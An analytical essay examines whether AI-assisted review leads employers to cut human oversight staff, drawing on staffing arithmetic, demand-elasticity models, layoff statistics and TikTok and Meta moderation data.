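# Does AI assistance to human reviewers lead organizations to cut oversight staff?

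## What counts as a cut in human oversight?

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the main activities as monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding. Much of this is ordinary paid work. Radiologists read scans, moderators judge posts, bank investigators clear payments that look like fraud, and pilots watch an autopilot. The people who do this work are oversight staff, whether the organization or a contractor employs them.

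Software now also does part of the checking. In AI-assisted review, it sorts or scores cases, or drafts judgements on them, before a person looks at them or instead of a person. Employers can stop paying for the reviewer time this saves, or use it for more checking. It is hard to tell from news reports which they have done, partly because the reports give job numbers, and oversight can shrink a good deal without job losses.

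### A flagged post, before and after AI

Suppose a user of a social network reports a post as harassment. Without AI, the report joins a queue. A moderator opens the post, compares it with the network's written rules, and removes it or leaves it up. If the poster objects, a moderator reviews it again. The process is designed so that a person eventually looks at every report, though on a large platform that may take a long time.

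With AI, a classifier (a program that has learned from past examples to recognise rule-breaking) scores the post, often before anybody has complained. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the usual next step in *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?* The service sets a confidence threshold, and any post that scores above it is either removed immediately or queued for a person to review. Someone whose post is removed can typically still appeal to a human reviewer. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, treats training the classifiers and training the moderators as preparation for this process.

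The order of review also changes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to have people review posts in order of arrival, but now ranks them by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Its software also sends each post to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. This is triage, which means sorting cases by risk so that people see only some of them, or see some more closely. Reviewers get the posts that the technology has missed or cannot decide, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

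Meta had handled spam this way for years before it extended the approach to every type of violation in 2020. It said in *How We Review Content* (2020) that its teams would become less likely to review low-severity reports about posts that few people were seeing or sharing. So a mildly abusive comment that a moderator would have read in 2019 might not have been reviewed by anyone in 2021, even if no moderator had lost a job. The number of posts that moderators review also depends heavily on the confidence threshold. If an engineer lowers it from 99% to 95%, a large number of posts may leave the human queue overnight without any layoffs.

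A flagged card payment goes through much the same steps, with an investigator in place of the moderator and a blocked payment in place of a removed post.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Companies and regulators often say that an automated system has a human in the loop, which ordinarily means that a person must approve its decisions or can overturn them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates these roles. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and "on the loop" if they stand outside the process but can intervene in it. Under the paper's definition, only someone on the loop can be an overseer, and only if they are prepared and able to monitor the system consciously. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds people "over the loop", who set objectives and review aggregate results, so they learn late about harm to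 any one individual.

A moderator who has to click "confirm" before every removal is in the loop in the strictest sense, but if the click has become routine, it "supplies no oversight at all", according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls case-by-case approval the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence at hand contradicts it, also encourages rubber-stamping.

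A person who approves every decision can, it seems, sometimes provide real oversight, since a moderator who actually reads the posts will catch errors. But a person can also approve decisions without overseeing them, so the phrase "human in the loop" is poor evidence about staffing. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a firm can meet the letter of that rule with one person who approves decisions without examining them. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires effective oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays some role, organizations have a reason to claim a human in the loop and to stay vague about what that human does.

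The most direct test of a review team is its catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers find and correct. An employer can measure this by slipping seeded test cases, which have known right answers, into reviewers' queues. If no catch rate has been published, outsiders have to rely on the number of reviewers and how much they review.

### Where the saved time goes

If software halves the staff time needed to review a queue of cases, the employer can halve the team, either by dismissing people or, less visibly, by not replacing those who leave. It can instead keep the team and process more cases. It can also keep both the team and the caseload and have people examine difficult cases more closely, for instance through double reading, in which two people independently judge the same case, as in European breast screening. Or it can give the same people other work, such as handling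 appeals, rewriting the rules or labelling examples for the next classifier.

That other work may not last. The Irish Times (2026) quotes a worker it calls Lindsay, one of 21,000 people cut by a large technology company. Lindsay said of the AI tools there that "they were using us to train something that [would] ultimately replace us".

Whether an organization uses the savings to cut reviewers or to check more depends largely on how much more checking it wants once checking gets cheaper. A little evidence suggests that employers don't think of dismissal first. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers had underestimated how much white-collar work could be automated. They raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans to match, expecting higher productivity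 instead. This evidence is about employers' plans, which they made before anyone had seen the savings.

### Four measures, and how they come apart

Four numbers describe most of what can happen to a review operation.

- Headcount is the number of people employed on review, whatever each of them does.
- Human reads per case is how many people, on average, look at one case.
- Minutes per case is the total time people spend reviewing, divided by all the cases, including those that nobody opened.
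- The unreviewed share is the fraction of cases decided with no human look at all.

A hypothetical team of ten moderators receives 2,000 posts a day, and each moderator has 400 minutes a day for reviewing. Each post gets two minutes from one moderator, which uses all 4,000 minutes. The employer then introduces a classifier. The table shows some possible outcomes.

| Arrangement | Headcount | Cases a day | Human reads per case | Minutes per case | Unreviewed share |
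|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| AI decides half the cases; half the team goes | 5 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Caseload doubles; AI decides half | 10 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Caseload doubles; people read everything, faster | 10 | 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| AI decides half; two people read each remaining case | 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| AI decides half; the team spends half its time on other work | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

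Only one of these five arrangements eliminates any jobs. In four of them, the average case gets half as much human time, and in three of those four the employer can truthfully say that it has kept every reviewer. The double-reading arrangement has the same headcount, number of reads and review minutes as the original operation, but half the posts now have no human reader.

A staffing floor sets the minimum number of people on a task, and a floor of ten would have blocked only the layoff. A workload cap sets the maximum number of cases one reviewer may handle in a given time, and a cap of 200 a day would have blocked only the arrangement in which people rush through everything. Neither rule would have stopped the classifier from deciding half the cases without human review.

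The share of all the cases that people read can fall even when they read as many posts as before. If the caseload doubles because the classifier finds 2,000 bad posts a day that no user reported, human reads per case halve, but the network now polices posts that nobody looked at previously. Whether that is a cut in oversight depends on whether one thinks the network's content or its decisions about people's posts need overseeing. Coverage of the content has grown, but 2,000 decisions a day now go unchecked, where previously there were none. The number of decisions is the right denominator for measuring whether people still check what machines decide, though few organizations will make it easy to find. Meta says that it has over 15,000 reviewers and that its technology removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it, but those two statements don't give the share of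 decisions that no person reviews.

Reporters also confuse cuts in workload with cuts in staff. In June 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, described a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of Meta's review workload for specific formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) covered similar news under the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. A 90% fall in workload could come with a 90% cut in headcount or no cut at all.

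By November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be correct, since the employees were describing headcount and Meta was describing accuracy.

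A company's total payroll is less useful than any of these numbers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests that firms may be cutting the roles most exposed to automation while hiring for new AI-related ones. If so, a company could eliminate its review team while its total payroll stayed stable.

### When did AI cause the cut?

To show that AI caused a fall in headcount, one has to establish that the AI now does the work the dismissed people did, that the timing fits, and that other causes do not explain the cut.

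Announcements omit the point about the work more often than any other. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), a layoff plan has to name the work that AI changes in the view of both Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, and the labour-data company Lightcast. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres has cut them because of AI in some sense, but no software has taken over their cases.

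California has written a version of this test into law. The act, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies to mass layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation that replaces or automates jobs. Employers must report to the state the number of such layoffs, the occupations affected, the job functions the technology will perform and the type of system. Drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) also covered employers who stop hiring for an occupation. An early version applied where the stop was "directly and primarily due to" AI, and a later one applied only where AI caused it "in whole", a standard that hardly any business decision would meet.

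The final act does not require notice of a hiring stop and leaves hiring stops to a state report due by January 2028. It defines a mass layoff as the layoff of 50 or more employees at one site within 30 days. A review team that shrinks because people leave and are not replaced will therefore not appear in the notices.

The timing of a cut can rule out AI more easily than it can confirm it as the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* finds that prospects in the occupations most exposed to AI were worsening before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. It names the rise in interest rates over 2022 and 2023 as another possible cause. For a review team, the relevant comparison is between the date of the cut and the date the software began deciding or drafting cases in bulk. Some employers cut staff before AI has delivered any gains, hoping that it will. Fortune's *90% of executives say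 AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs even though nine in ten executives see no productivity gain from AI so far. In such cases, a belief about AI may have caused the layoffs, and the work is either piling up or going undone.

Among the rival causes, moving work abroad is probably the easiest to mistake for automation. Duneja (2026) reports in *The AI layoff question* that Qantas announced 850 job cuts in 2026 as part of an AI-driven overhaul that also sends some corporate functions overseas, and that the workers' union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Cost-cutting is another possible cause. Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI‑washing' job cuts* cites pandemic over-hiring and tariff costs that firms would rather not mention for fear of a political row.

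Two more causes matter especially for oversight staff. A platform that loosens its rules needs fewer moderators, with or without AI. And when reviewers work for a contractor, the client can cut them by letting the contract end. The contractor then gives "contract termination" as its reason for the layoffs, which is true but doesn't show whether the client's software took over the reviewers' work. These causes can also combine, since software that drafts judgements may make it practical to move the remaining work to a cheaper country.

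Employers' own explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of AI's effect. US employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, about 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, as Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Over the same period, all announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI may be displacing more people, or employers may have become more likely to cite it as the reason. The consultancy Oxford Economics leans towards the second explanation, arguing in a January 2026 analysis covered by Fortune (2026) that crediting AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than alternatives such as admitting to past over-hiring.

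On official forms, the bias seems to run the other way. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a mass-layoff notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed a layoff to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Perhaps AI caused none of those layoffs, but employers had no guidance on whether the question was compulsory or whether AI had to be the only reason or just one of several. The New York notices and the national count cover different sets of layoffs, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but an outsider would put AI's share of job cuts at a fifth based on the announcements and at zero based on the forms.

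Better evidence of whether a staff cut reduced human oversight comes from how many cases arrived before and after the cut, who or what decided them, and whether the employer soon advertised the same jobs in India or the Philippines.

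## When does saving reviewers' time lead to fewer reviewers?

Four quantities determine how many reviewers an organization needs, and a short formula links them:

N = V × s × t / H

The number of reviewers an organization needs is N = Vst/H, where V is the number of cases that arrive each month, s is the share that people review, t is the minutes a person spends on each of those, and H is the minutes each reviewer has for reviewing in a month. Suppose a million cases arrive each month, people review 10% of them for six minutes each, and each reviewer has 6,000 minutes (100 hours) left after breaks, training and meetings. The organization needs 100 reviewers. If software drafts the judgements and cuts the time per case to three minutes, the organization needs 50.

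Halving the share of cases that people see would also bring the team down to 50, but only if the average time per case stayed the same. It would probably rise, because software tends to take the easy cases. Suppose 80% of the 100,000 reviewed cases are easy and take four minutes, while the rest take 14, for an average of six. If software then decides all the easy ones, s falls from 10% to 2%. A manager who still budgets six minutes per case will conclude that 20 reviewers are enough, but the 20,000 hard cases need 47.

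All of this holds V fixed. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is about whether V changes when the work gets cheaper.

### How demand changes the answer

The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) builds a simple model around it. An industry's output is A × L, where L is the number of workers and A is the output of each worker. Competition pushes the price, p, down to the labour cost of one unit, w / A, where w is the wage. Output has to match the demand at that price, D(p), so L = D(p) / A. A 1% rise in productivity reduces the labour in each unit by 1%, but it also lowers the price by 1%, which raises sales by e%. Employment grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

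If a review takes t minutes, a reviewer's productivity is 1/t cases per minute. If the cost of a review is proportional to t, and the volume of cases, V, responds to that cost with a constant elasticity e, then V varies as t^(−e) and the number of reviewers needed, N, varies as t^(1−e). The table shows what happens to the team of 100 when the time per case falls from six minutes to three.

| Elasticity | Cases people review each month | Reviewers needed |
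|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 141,000 | 71 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283,000 | 141 |

The results are the same if the employer still receives a million cases but sends a larger share of them to people. At an elasticity of 0.5, people review 41% more cases but 29 reviewers lose their jobs, so an employer could expand human review while cutting staff.

In the table, the reviewer's time is the whole cost of a case, but there are often other costs. If the reviewer's time is a fifth of the price, halving it lowers the price by only 10%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, volume then rises by about 17%, and the team shrinks from 100 reviewers to 59. The price may fall even less, because the software costs money and a firm with few competitors may keep the savings as profit.

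Elasticities also change over time. Bessen's very rough estimates for three American industries all start well above 1 and end close to zero. Cotton went from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. When cloth was expensive, people couldn't afford it for most of those uses, so each fall in price led them to buy much more. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Once people had about as much cloth as they wanted, lower prices increased sales only slightly. Broadwoven fabric mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of that loss.

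The model applies only while people still do part of the job. Bessen points out that if software takes over all of it, demand no longer affects employment. Such complete automation has been rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found that only elevator operators had largely disappeared because of automation by 2010. Some kinds of review could be an exception, because an employer can automate the whole decision for a category of cases, as platforms do with spam. Extra demand in that category then creates no work for reviewers.

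### Review as a cost and review as a product

Without a measured elasticity for review work, the best guide to whether faster review will reduce staff is probably who pays for it. A social network earns nothing from reading one more reported post, and its caseload depends on user reports and classifier flags, which don't increase when moderators work faster. A bank that clears payment alerts is in much the same position. Managers of these teams usually have a target, such as clearing the queue within a day, and faster review lets them meet it with fewer people. The elasticity is unlikely to be exactly zero, since cheaper review lets an employer open cases it used to skip, but someone inside the organization has to argue for spending the savings that way.

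Clinics that bill for each scan they read, and law firms that bill for searching clients' documents, can earn more by doing more of this work. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals rose during the boom in electronic discovery, in which software searches legal documents for evidence. This is a correlation in a growing market, but also one of the few historical examples that involve something like review. Radiology may be another, if cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans.

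A backlog can hide the difference for a while. In the example above, the 50 spare reviewers could clear 300,000 waiting cases in three months at three minutes each. The backlog gives the employer a good reason to keep them, but only until it is cleared. Until then, an outsider would see a stable team with rising output.

### The bank tellers

American bank tellers are the best-known case of automation without job losses. The number of teller jobs did not fall as cash machines took over two of their most common tasks, dispensing cash and taking deposits. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because banks wanted staff who could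 get to know small-business customers and sell them services.

Thirteen tellers per branch in 1.43 times as many branches is about 93% of the original number, so on this arithmetic urban teller jobs fell by about 7%, even if the national total held up. If banks opened every new branch because tellers had become cheaper, the elasticity was about 0.83, just below the break-even point. Banks may have had other reasons to open branches, in which case the true figure was lower.

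The essayist David Oks calls the teller story "something of a minor parable of the economics profession". But teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and job postings by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts teller jobs at 339,200 in 2025 and projects that they will fall another 13% by 2035. It cites online banking, which reduces branch visits, as well as better cash machines and video kiosks that let one teller serve several locations.

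So partial automation can leave employment roughly level for decades if the employer has a reason to expand. But bank tellers are weak evidence about oversight staff. They served customers in branches that existed to win business, so their situation was more like the clinic's than the moderation queue's. Their jobs also depended on how many branches banks wanted, which changed for reasons largely unrelated to how fast a teller could work.

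### The law of stretched systems

Researchers who watch people at work argue instead that saved time goes into doing more. David Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this the "law of stretched systems" and says many researchers had noted it before. Under this law, every system runs at its capacity, and people use any improvement, such as better technology, to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". Woods quotes a review of the Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner, who found that much of the equipment meant to ease the operator's burden added to it. Commanders used almost every advance to ask people to do more, do it faster or do it in more complex ways. Woods thinks the same description would fit health care or air traffic management.

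A more recent parallel comes from office work. Laura Counts, writing for the University of California, describes a study in which Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan observed a 200-person American technology company for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees with access to generative AI took on tasks that would previously have been someone else's, worked during their former breaks, and kept several tasks running at once, often without being asked. Ye warns that constantly switching between tasks and having less time to recover can impair judgement and increase errors over time.

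The law predicts that the organization will find a use for the time saved, so reviewers will work as hard as before. This holds just as well for a team of 50 as for a team of 100, so it doesn't imply that reviewers' jobs are safe. The evidence for the law is observational and does not include staffing records. Ye and Ranganathan's study covers one company, whose employees were not reviewers and seem to have had considerable freedom to choose their tasks. A moderator with a fixed queue can't choose to take on other kinds of work, although a manager can raise the quota.

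The law gives a reason to doubt the common promise that AI will free reviewers to think harder about each case. If Woods is right, an organization under pressure will use the time saved to review more cases unless something prevents it. Woods also criticises what Woods calls the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the system. The manager who budgeted for 20 reviewers when the hard cases needed 47 made that mistake.

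### Shortages, laws and unseen errors

Employers' staffing decisions depend on labor shortages as well as elasticity. If an employer needs 100 reviewers and can find only 70, AI will fill that gap before it makes anyone redundant. In the running example, the time per case has to fall below 4.2 minutes before the 70 have too little to do. A shortage also makes cuts riskier, because people who leave are hard to replace.

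A law that requires a person to decide every case fixes the share of cases people review (s) at 100%, but it doesn't fix the time they spend on each case (t). The employer can still halve the team by halving that time. A legal minimum crew size, like those for airlines, directly sets a floor on the number of staff (N).

An employer that is financially liable for each error its reviewers miss has a reason to keep the time they spend on each case high. If the penalty falls instead on the reviewer who signs the decision, that reviewer has a reason to slow down, but the employer may not have a reason to hire more reviewers.

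These considerations only restrain an employer that can see its missed errors, and most missed errors are hard to see. Suppose the AI's draft judgements are wrong in 2% of the 100,000 cases that people review each month, which makes 2,000 errors. If a team of 100 catches 80% of them and a hurried team of 50 catches 60%, the smaller team lets through 400 more wrong decisions a month. The employer knows how much it saves on salaries but has no list of those 400 decisions. Some of the people affected will complain, but others won't know that anything went wrong, and a fraudster whose payment goes through won't report it. Seeded test cases would give the employer an estimate, but they cost money and may reveal more missed errors than it would like. This probably pushes employers to cut more staff than they would if they could see the added errors as clearly as the savings.

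### What employers report

Surveys of firms in 2025 and 2026 show a modest tilt towards fewer jobs. In a 2026 report for the data company S&P Global, De Lima, Johnston and Malin subtract the share of firms that reduced their workforce because of AI from the share that increased it. The result was −5 percentage points worldwide over the previous 12 months, whereas the company's earlier report had found a neutral to slightly positive effect. For the following year, firms expected −2 points overall, with small firms expecting +3, medium-sized firms +2 and large firms −13.

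These balances give every firm equal weight, so a company that dismisses 5,000 people counts as much as one that hires two. Since the large firms are the pessimistic ones, the effect on jobs is probably worse than −5 points suggests. But the answers are managers' opinions about what AI caused. De Lima and colleagues also found that 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. That is far more than AI could plausibly explain, and they conclude that other factors were probably at least as important in many cases.

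Only 24% of organizations in a related survey gave headcount reduction as an aim of their AI projects, against 64% for process efficiency and 59% for employee productivity. But an employer can aim for efficiency and then find that it has too many people. Review work may also be more exposed than the average job. Across all AI projects, 22% aim to operate without any human intervention. For identity verification, 29% do, and another 28% aim for mostly automated systems under human oversight. Fraud detection and regulatory reporting showed a similar pattern, and De Lima and colleagues say this may put pressure on "review-heavy roles" in those fields.

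### How far to trust the job-cut counts

The Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts record only the reasons employers give for their cuts. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that the labour data show no sign of AI replacing large numbers of workers.

The monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. Employers cited AI for 15,341 cuts in March 2026, a quarter of that month's total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. By the end of July the year's count stood at 112,713. The total for the year to November implies fewer than 9,000 in August, September and October combined. November alone had 20,992, more than 16 times October's figure, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. A few large announcements probably account for most of the movement, since the amount of work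 that AI can do did not collapse in August and recover in November.

Some of those announcements concern jobs that still exist. Blumenfeld's list of November news includes a plan by Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and a plan with such a distant deadline can change several times before anyone leaves.

AI's share of announced US job cuts rose from under 5% in the first 11 months of 2025, according to BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025), to 21% in the same months of 2026. Part of the rise comes from a fall in other kinds of cuts, above all in government, where announced cuts dropped by 92%. Measured against 2025's larger total, AI's share in 2026 would be about 12%, which is still a large increase.

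The counts are reasonable evidence that more employers, in more industries, now give AI as a reason for job cuts. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite it. But the counts don't help much in measuring cuts to oversight staff, because a breakdown by industry doesn't show how many of an insurer's lost jobs involved checking claims.

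### Employers that hired people back

Some employers have reversed their job cuts, but a tally of announced cuts still includes them. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* collects three examples from other outlets. Ford is rehiring hundreds of engineers after quality problems with the AI systems that had replaced them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia is reversing cuts to its customer service staff because its AI systems were "unable to cope". Klarna, a payments company, rehired people after its AI customer service made things worse for users.

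EMARKETER also cites a survey by Robert Half, a recruitment firm, in which 32% of US hiring managers said they had eliminated a role primarily because of AI and later rehired for the same or a similar one. The figure is a share of managers rather than of jobs, so it would include a manager who cut ten posts and refilled one. Robert Half also has a commercial interest in employers believing they need to hire.

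Still, the three companies found out that they had cut too far, probably because the effects were easy to see. Bank customers who can't get an answer complain or leave, and a badly designed car part eventually fails. The errors a review team misses are often much harder to notice, so an employer that has cut its fraud investigators or moderators too deeply may go a long time without learning that it should hire some of them back.

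## Did AI moderation shrink content moderation teams?

TikTok has about two-fifths fewer moderators for the European Union than in mid-2024, although its EU audience has grown by about a quarter since then. Meta announced in 2026 that it would pay for less outside moderation as its AI improved, but it has disclosed much less about how many moderators it has lost. Software has taken over much of the moderators' work at both companies, but it is hard to say how many of the job losses this explains, because both were also reorganising for other reasons.

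### TikTok's EU figures

EU law requires the largest platforms to publish their moderator numbers twice a year. TikTok had 6,287 moderators in the last three months of 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024, according to Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. The total had fallen to 5,807 by December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. For the first half of 2025, Social Media Today gives only a percentage, a fall of 26% since September 2023. If TikTok had about as many moderators that September as it did at the end of the year, roughly 4,650 remained. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports 3,738 moderators, 64 more than in the previous half-year.

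| Period | Moderators | EU users a month (millions) | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 135.9 | 46.3 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | 150 | 42.4 |
| Second half of 2024 | 5,807 | 159.1 | 36.5 |
| First half of 2025 | about 4,650 | 169 | about 27 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178 | 20.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 | 19.8 |

The number of moderators per million users has more than halved. It fell even in 2026, when the team grew slightly, because the number of users grew faster.

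The totals also don't show how the moderators' work changed. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, TikTok's team grew by 67 people. But Kroet reports that the number of English-language moderators fell from 2,334 to 1,498 and the number of German ones from 837 to 597. The number with no assigned language, who review things like profiles and photos, rose from 413 to 1,508. Some of this may be relabelling. If it isn't, TikTok lost over 1,000 people who could judge English or German posts while its headcount rose. It had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

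The EU changed its reporting rules partway through this series. Since 1 July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template, and the first reports in the new format covered the second half of that year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked eight platforms' reports and found problems with all of them. It notes that a moderator who knows several languages may be counted once under each, so adding up the language counts can overstate a team's size. This double counting need not affect the totals in the table, but TikTok may have changed whom it includes in its total, and the paper's comparison doesn't settle whether it did.

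A new counting rule could explain at most part of the fall. On the estimate above, the number of moderators fell by roughly 2,700 between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, and about 1,700 of that drop had occurred by June 2025, under the old rules. The remaining drop of about 1,000 is doubtful because it coincides with the new template. The small rise in 2026 is based on two reports in the same format.

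### How much people still review

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and Social Media Today puts the automated share at 93.8%. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million, 94.1% of them without human review. People therefore had a part in about 6.9 million removals in the first period and 6.1 million in the second. The moderation team grew by 64 people while the share of removals it had a part in fell from 6.2% to 5.9%.

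TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives only 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Most of the increase to 112 million probably comes from comments, which TikTok included for the first time in the second half of the year, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Comments are short and plentiful, so including them may also have raised the automated share.

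The 94.1% also covers only removals, so it isn't the unreviewed share of all TikTok's decisions. It leaves out the posts that moderators reviewed and kept, and the far larger number that software let through without anyone looking. It is therefore unclear where TikTok's moderators spend most of their time. A team that removes fewer posts may be reviewing fewer, or it may be spending its time on difficult posts that turn out to be allowed.

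### The London redundancies

Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The plan put more than 400 jobs at risk. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that TikTok said it would concentrate the work in fewer places worldwide and invest in AI to scale up its moderation. London is outside the EU, so these jobs belong in the EU series only if the people in them moderated EU posts.

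The TUC's open letter *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs* called TikTok's job cuts "union-busting". TikTok had announced them eight days before its London moderators were due to vote on union recognition, and a few months after promising hundreds of new jobs in Britain. The unions and campaigners who signed the letter said that TikTok wanted to replace these moderators with AI and with workers in places like Kenya and the Philippines. They saw no business case for this, since TikTok's revenue in the UK and Europe had grown by 40%.

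Growing revenue is weak evidence against automation as the reason for the plan, because a profitable company can still want a cheaper way to moderate. The date of the vote is stronger evidence. But TikTok was also cutting trust and safety staff elsewhere, including at its German head office in Berlin, which suggests that the London vote wasn't the only reason for the plan, though it may have affected the timing.

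The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked TikTok how it would protect users after the cuts. Ali Law, a public policy director at TikTok, replied in November 2025 that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that TikTok had presented no "credible data" for this, and the committee noted that TikTok hadn't shared its risk assessment. TikTok called these criticisms inaccurate and pointed to its quarterly statistics. Law's mention of third parties supports part of the unions' account, since it means other companies' staff would do some of the work.

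In April 2026, after a hearing, TikTok (2026) sent the committee these worldwide figures.

| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Removed videos as a share of those published | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Share of misinformation removals made before anyone reported the video | 98.8% | 99.2% |
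| Share of misinformation removals made within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Share of misinformation removals made before anyone watched the video | 80.1% | 93.0% |

Law added that TikTok had spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025, but gave no moderator numbers.

### Why removals don't measure what moderators missed

Every figure in that table describes videos that TikTok removed, so none of them counts harmful videos that stayed up. Misinformation removals more than doubled, but that could be because TikTok got better at finding misinformation or because users posted twice as much of it. Law acknowledges in the letter that removal figures can rise or fall for many reasons.

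The second row of the table is labeled "violative videos", but it counts only the videos TikTok caught, so it can't show how many TikTok missed. If the 175 million videos caught in the last quarter of 2025 were 0.5% of the total, users published about 35 billion videos that quarter, up from about 22 billion a year earlier. Even if TikTok caught every video that broke the rules in 2024, the 2025 figures fit two different outcomes. If 0.7% of videos still broke the rules, TikTok missed 70 million out of about 245 million, but if the rate fell to 0.5%, TikTok again caught them all.

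TikTok's accuracy claims have a similar weakness. It reported accuracy of about 99% for its moderation technology in 2024 and the first half of 2025, but 91.8% in its first report under the new EU template. The new figure probably measures something different, because a sudden eightfold rise in errors would be strange. The same report gives a precision of 97.6% (the share of automated removals that were correct) and a recall of 93.8% (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught).

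Recall should reflect the violating posts that the software missed, but TikTok's recall figure is identical to the share of violating content that it handled without human review. This suggests that TikTok counted only the content it had acted on as violating. If so, the software's "misses" are only the posts that people caught instead.

The recall and precision figures support the same conclusion. With a recall of 93.8%, the software catches 938 of every 1,000 rule-breaking posts and misses 62. With a precision of 97.6%, it also removes about 23 innocent posts, for a total of 85 errors. If those errors amount to 8.2% of the posts in the test, the test contained only about 1,037 posts for every 1,000 that broke the rules. So if TikTok calculated all three figures from the same posts, about 96% of those posts broke the rules, whereas TikTok removes only about 0.5% of the videos that users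 publish. Such a test set would consist almost entirely of posts that people or software had already found.

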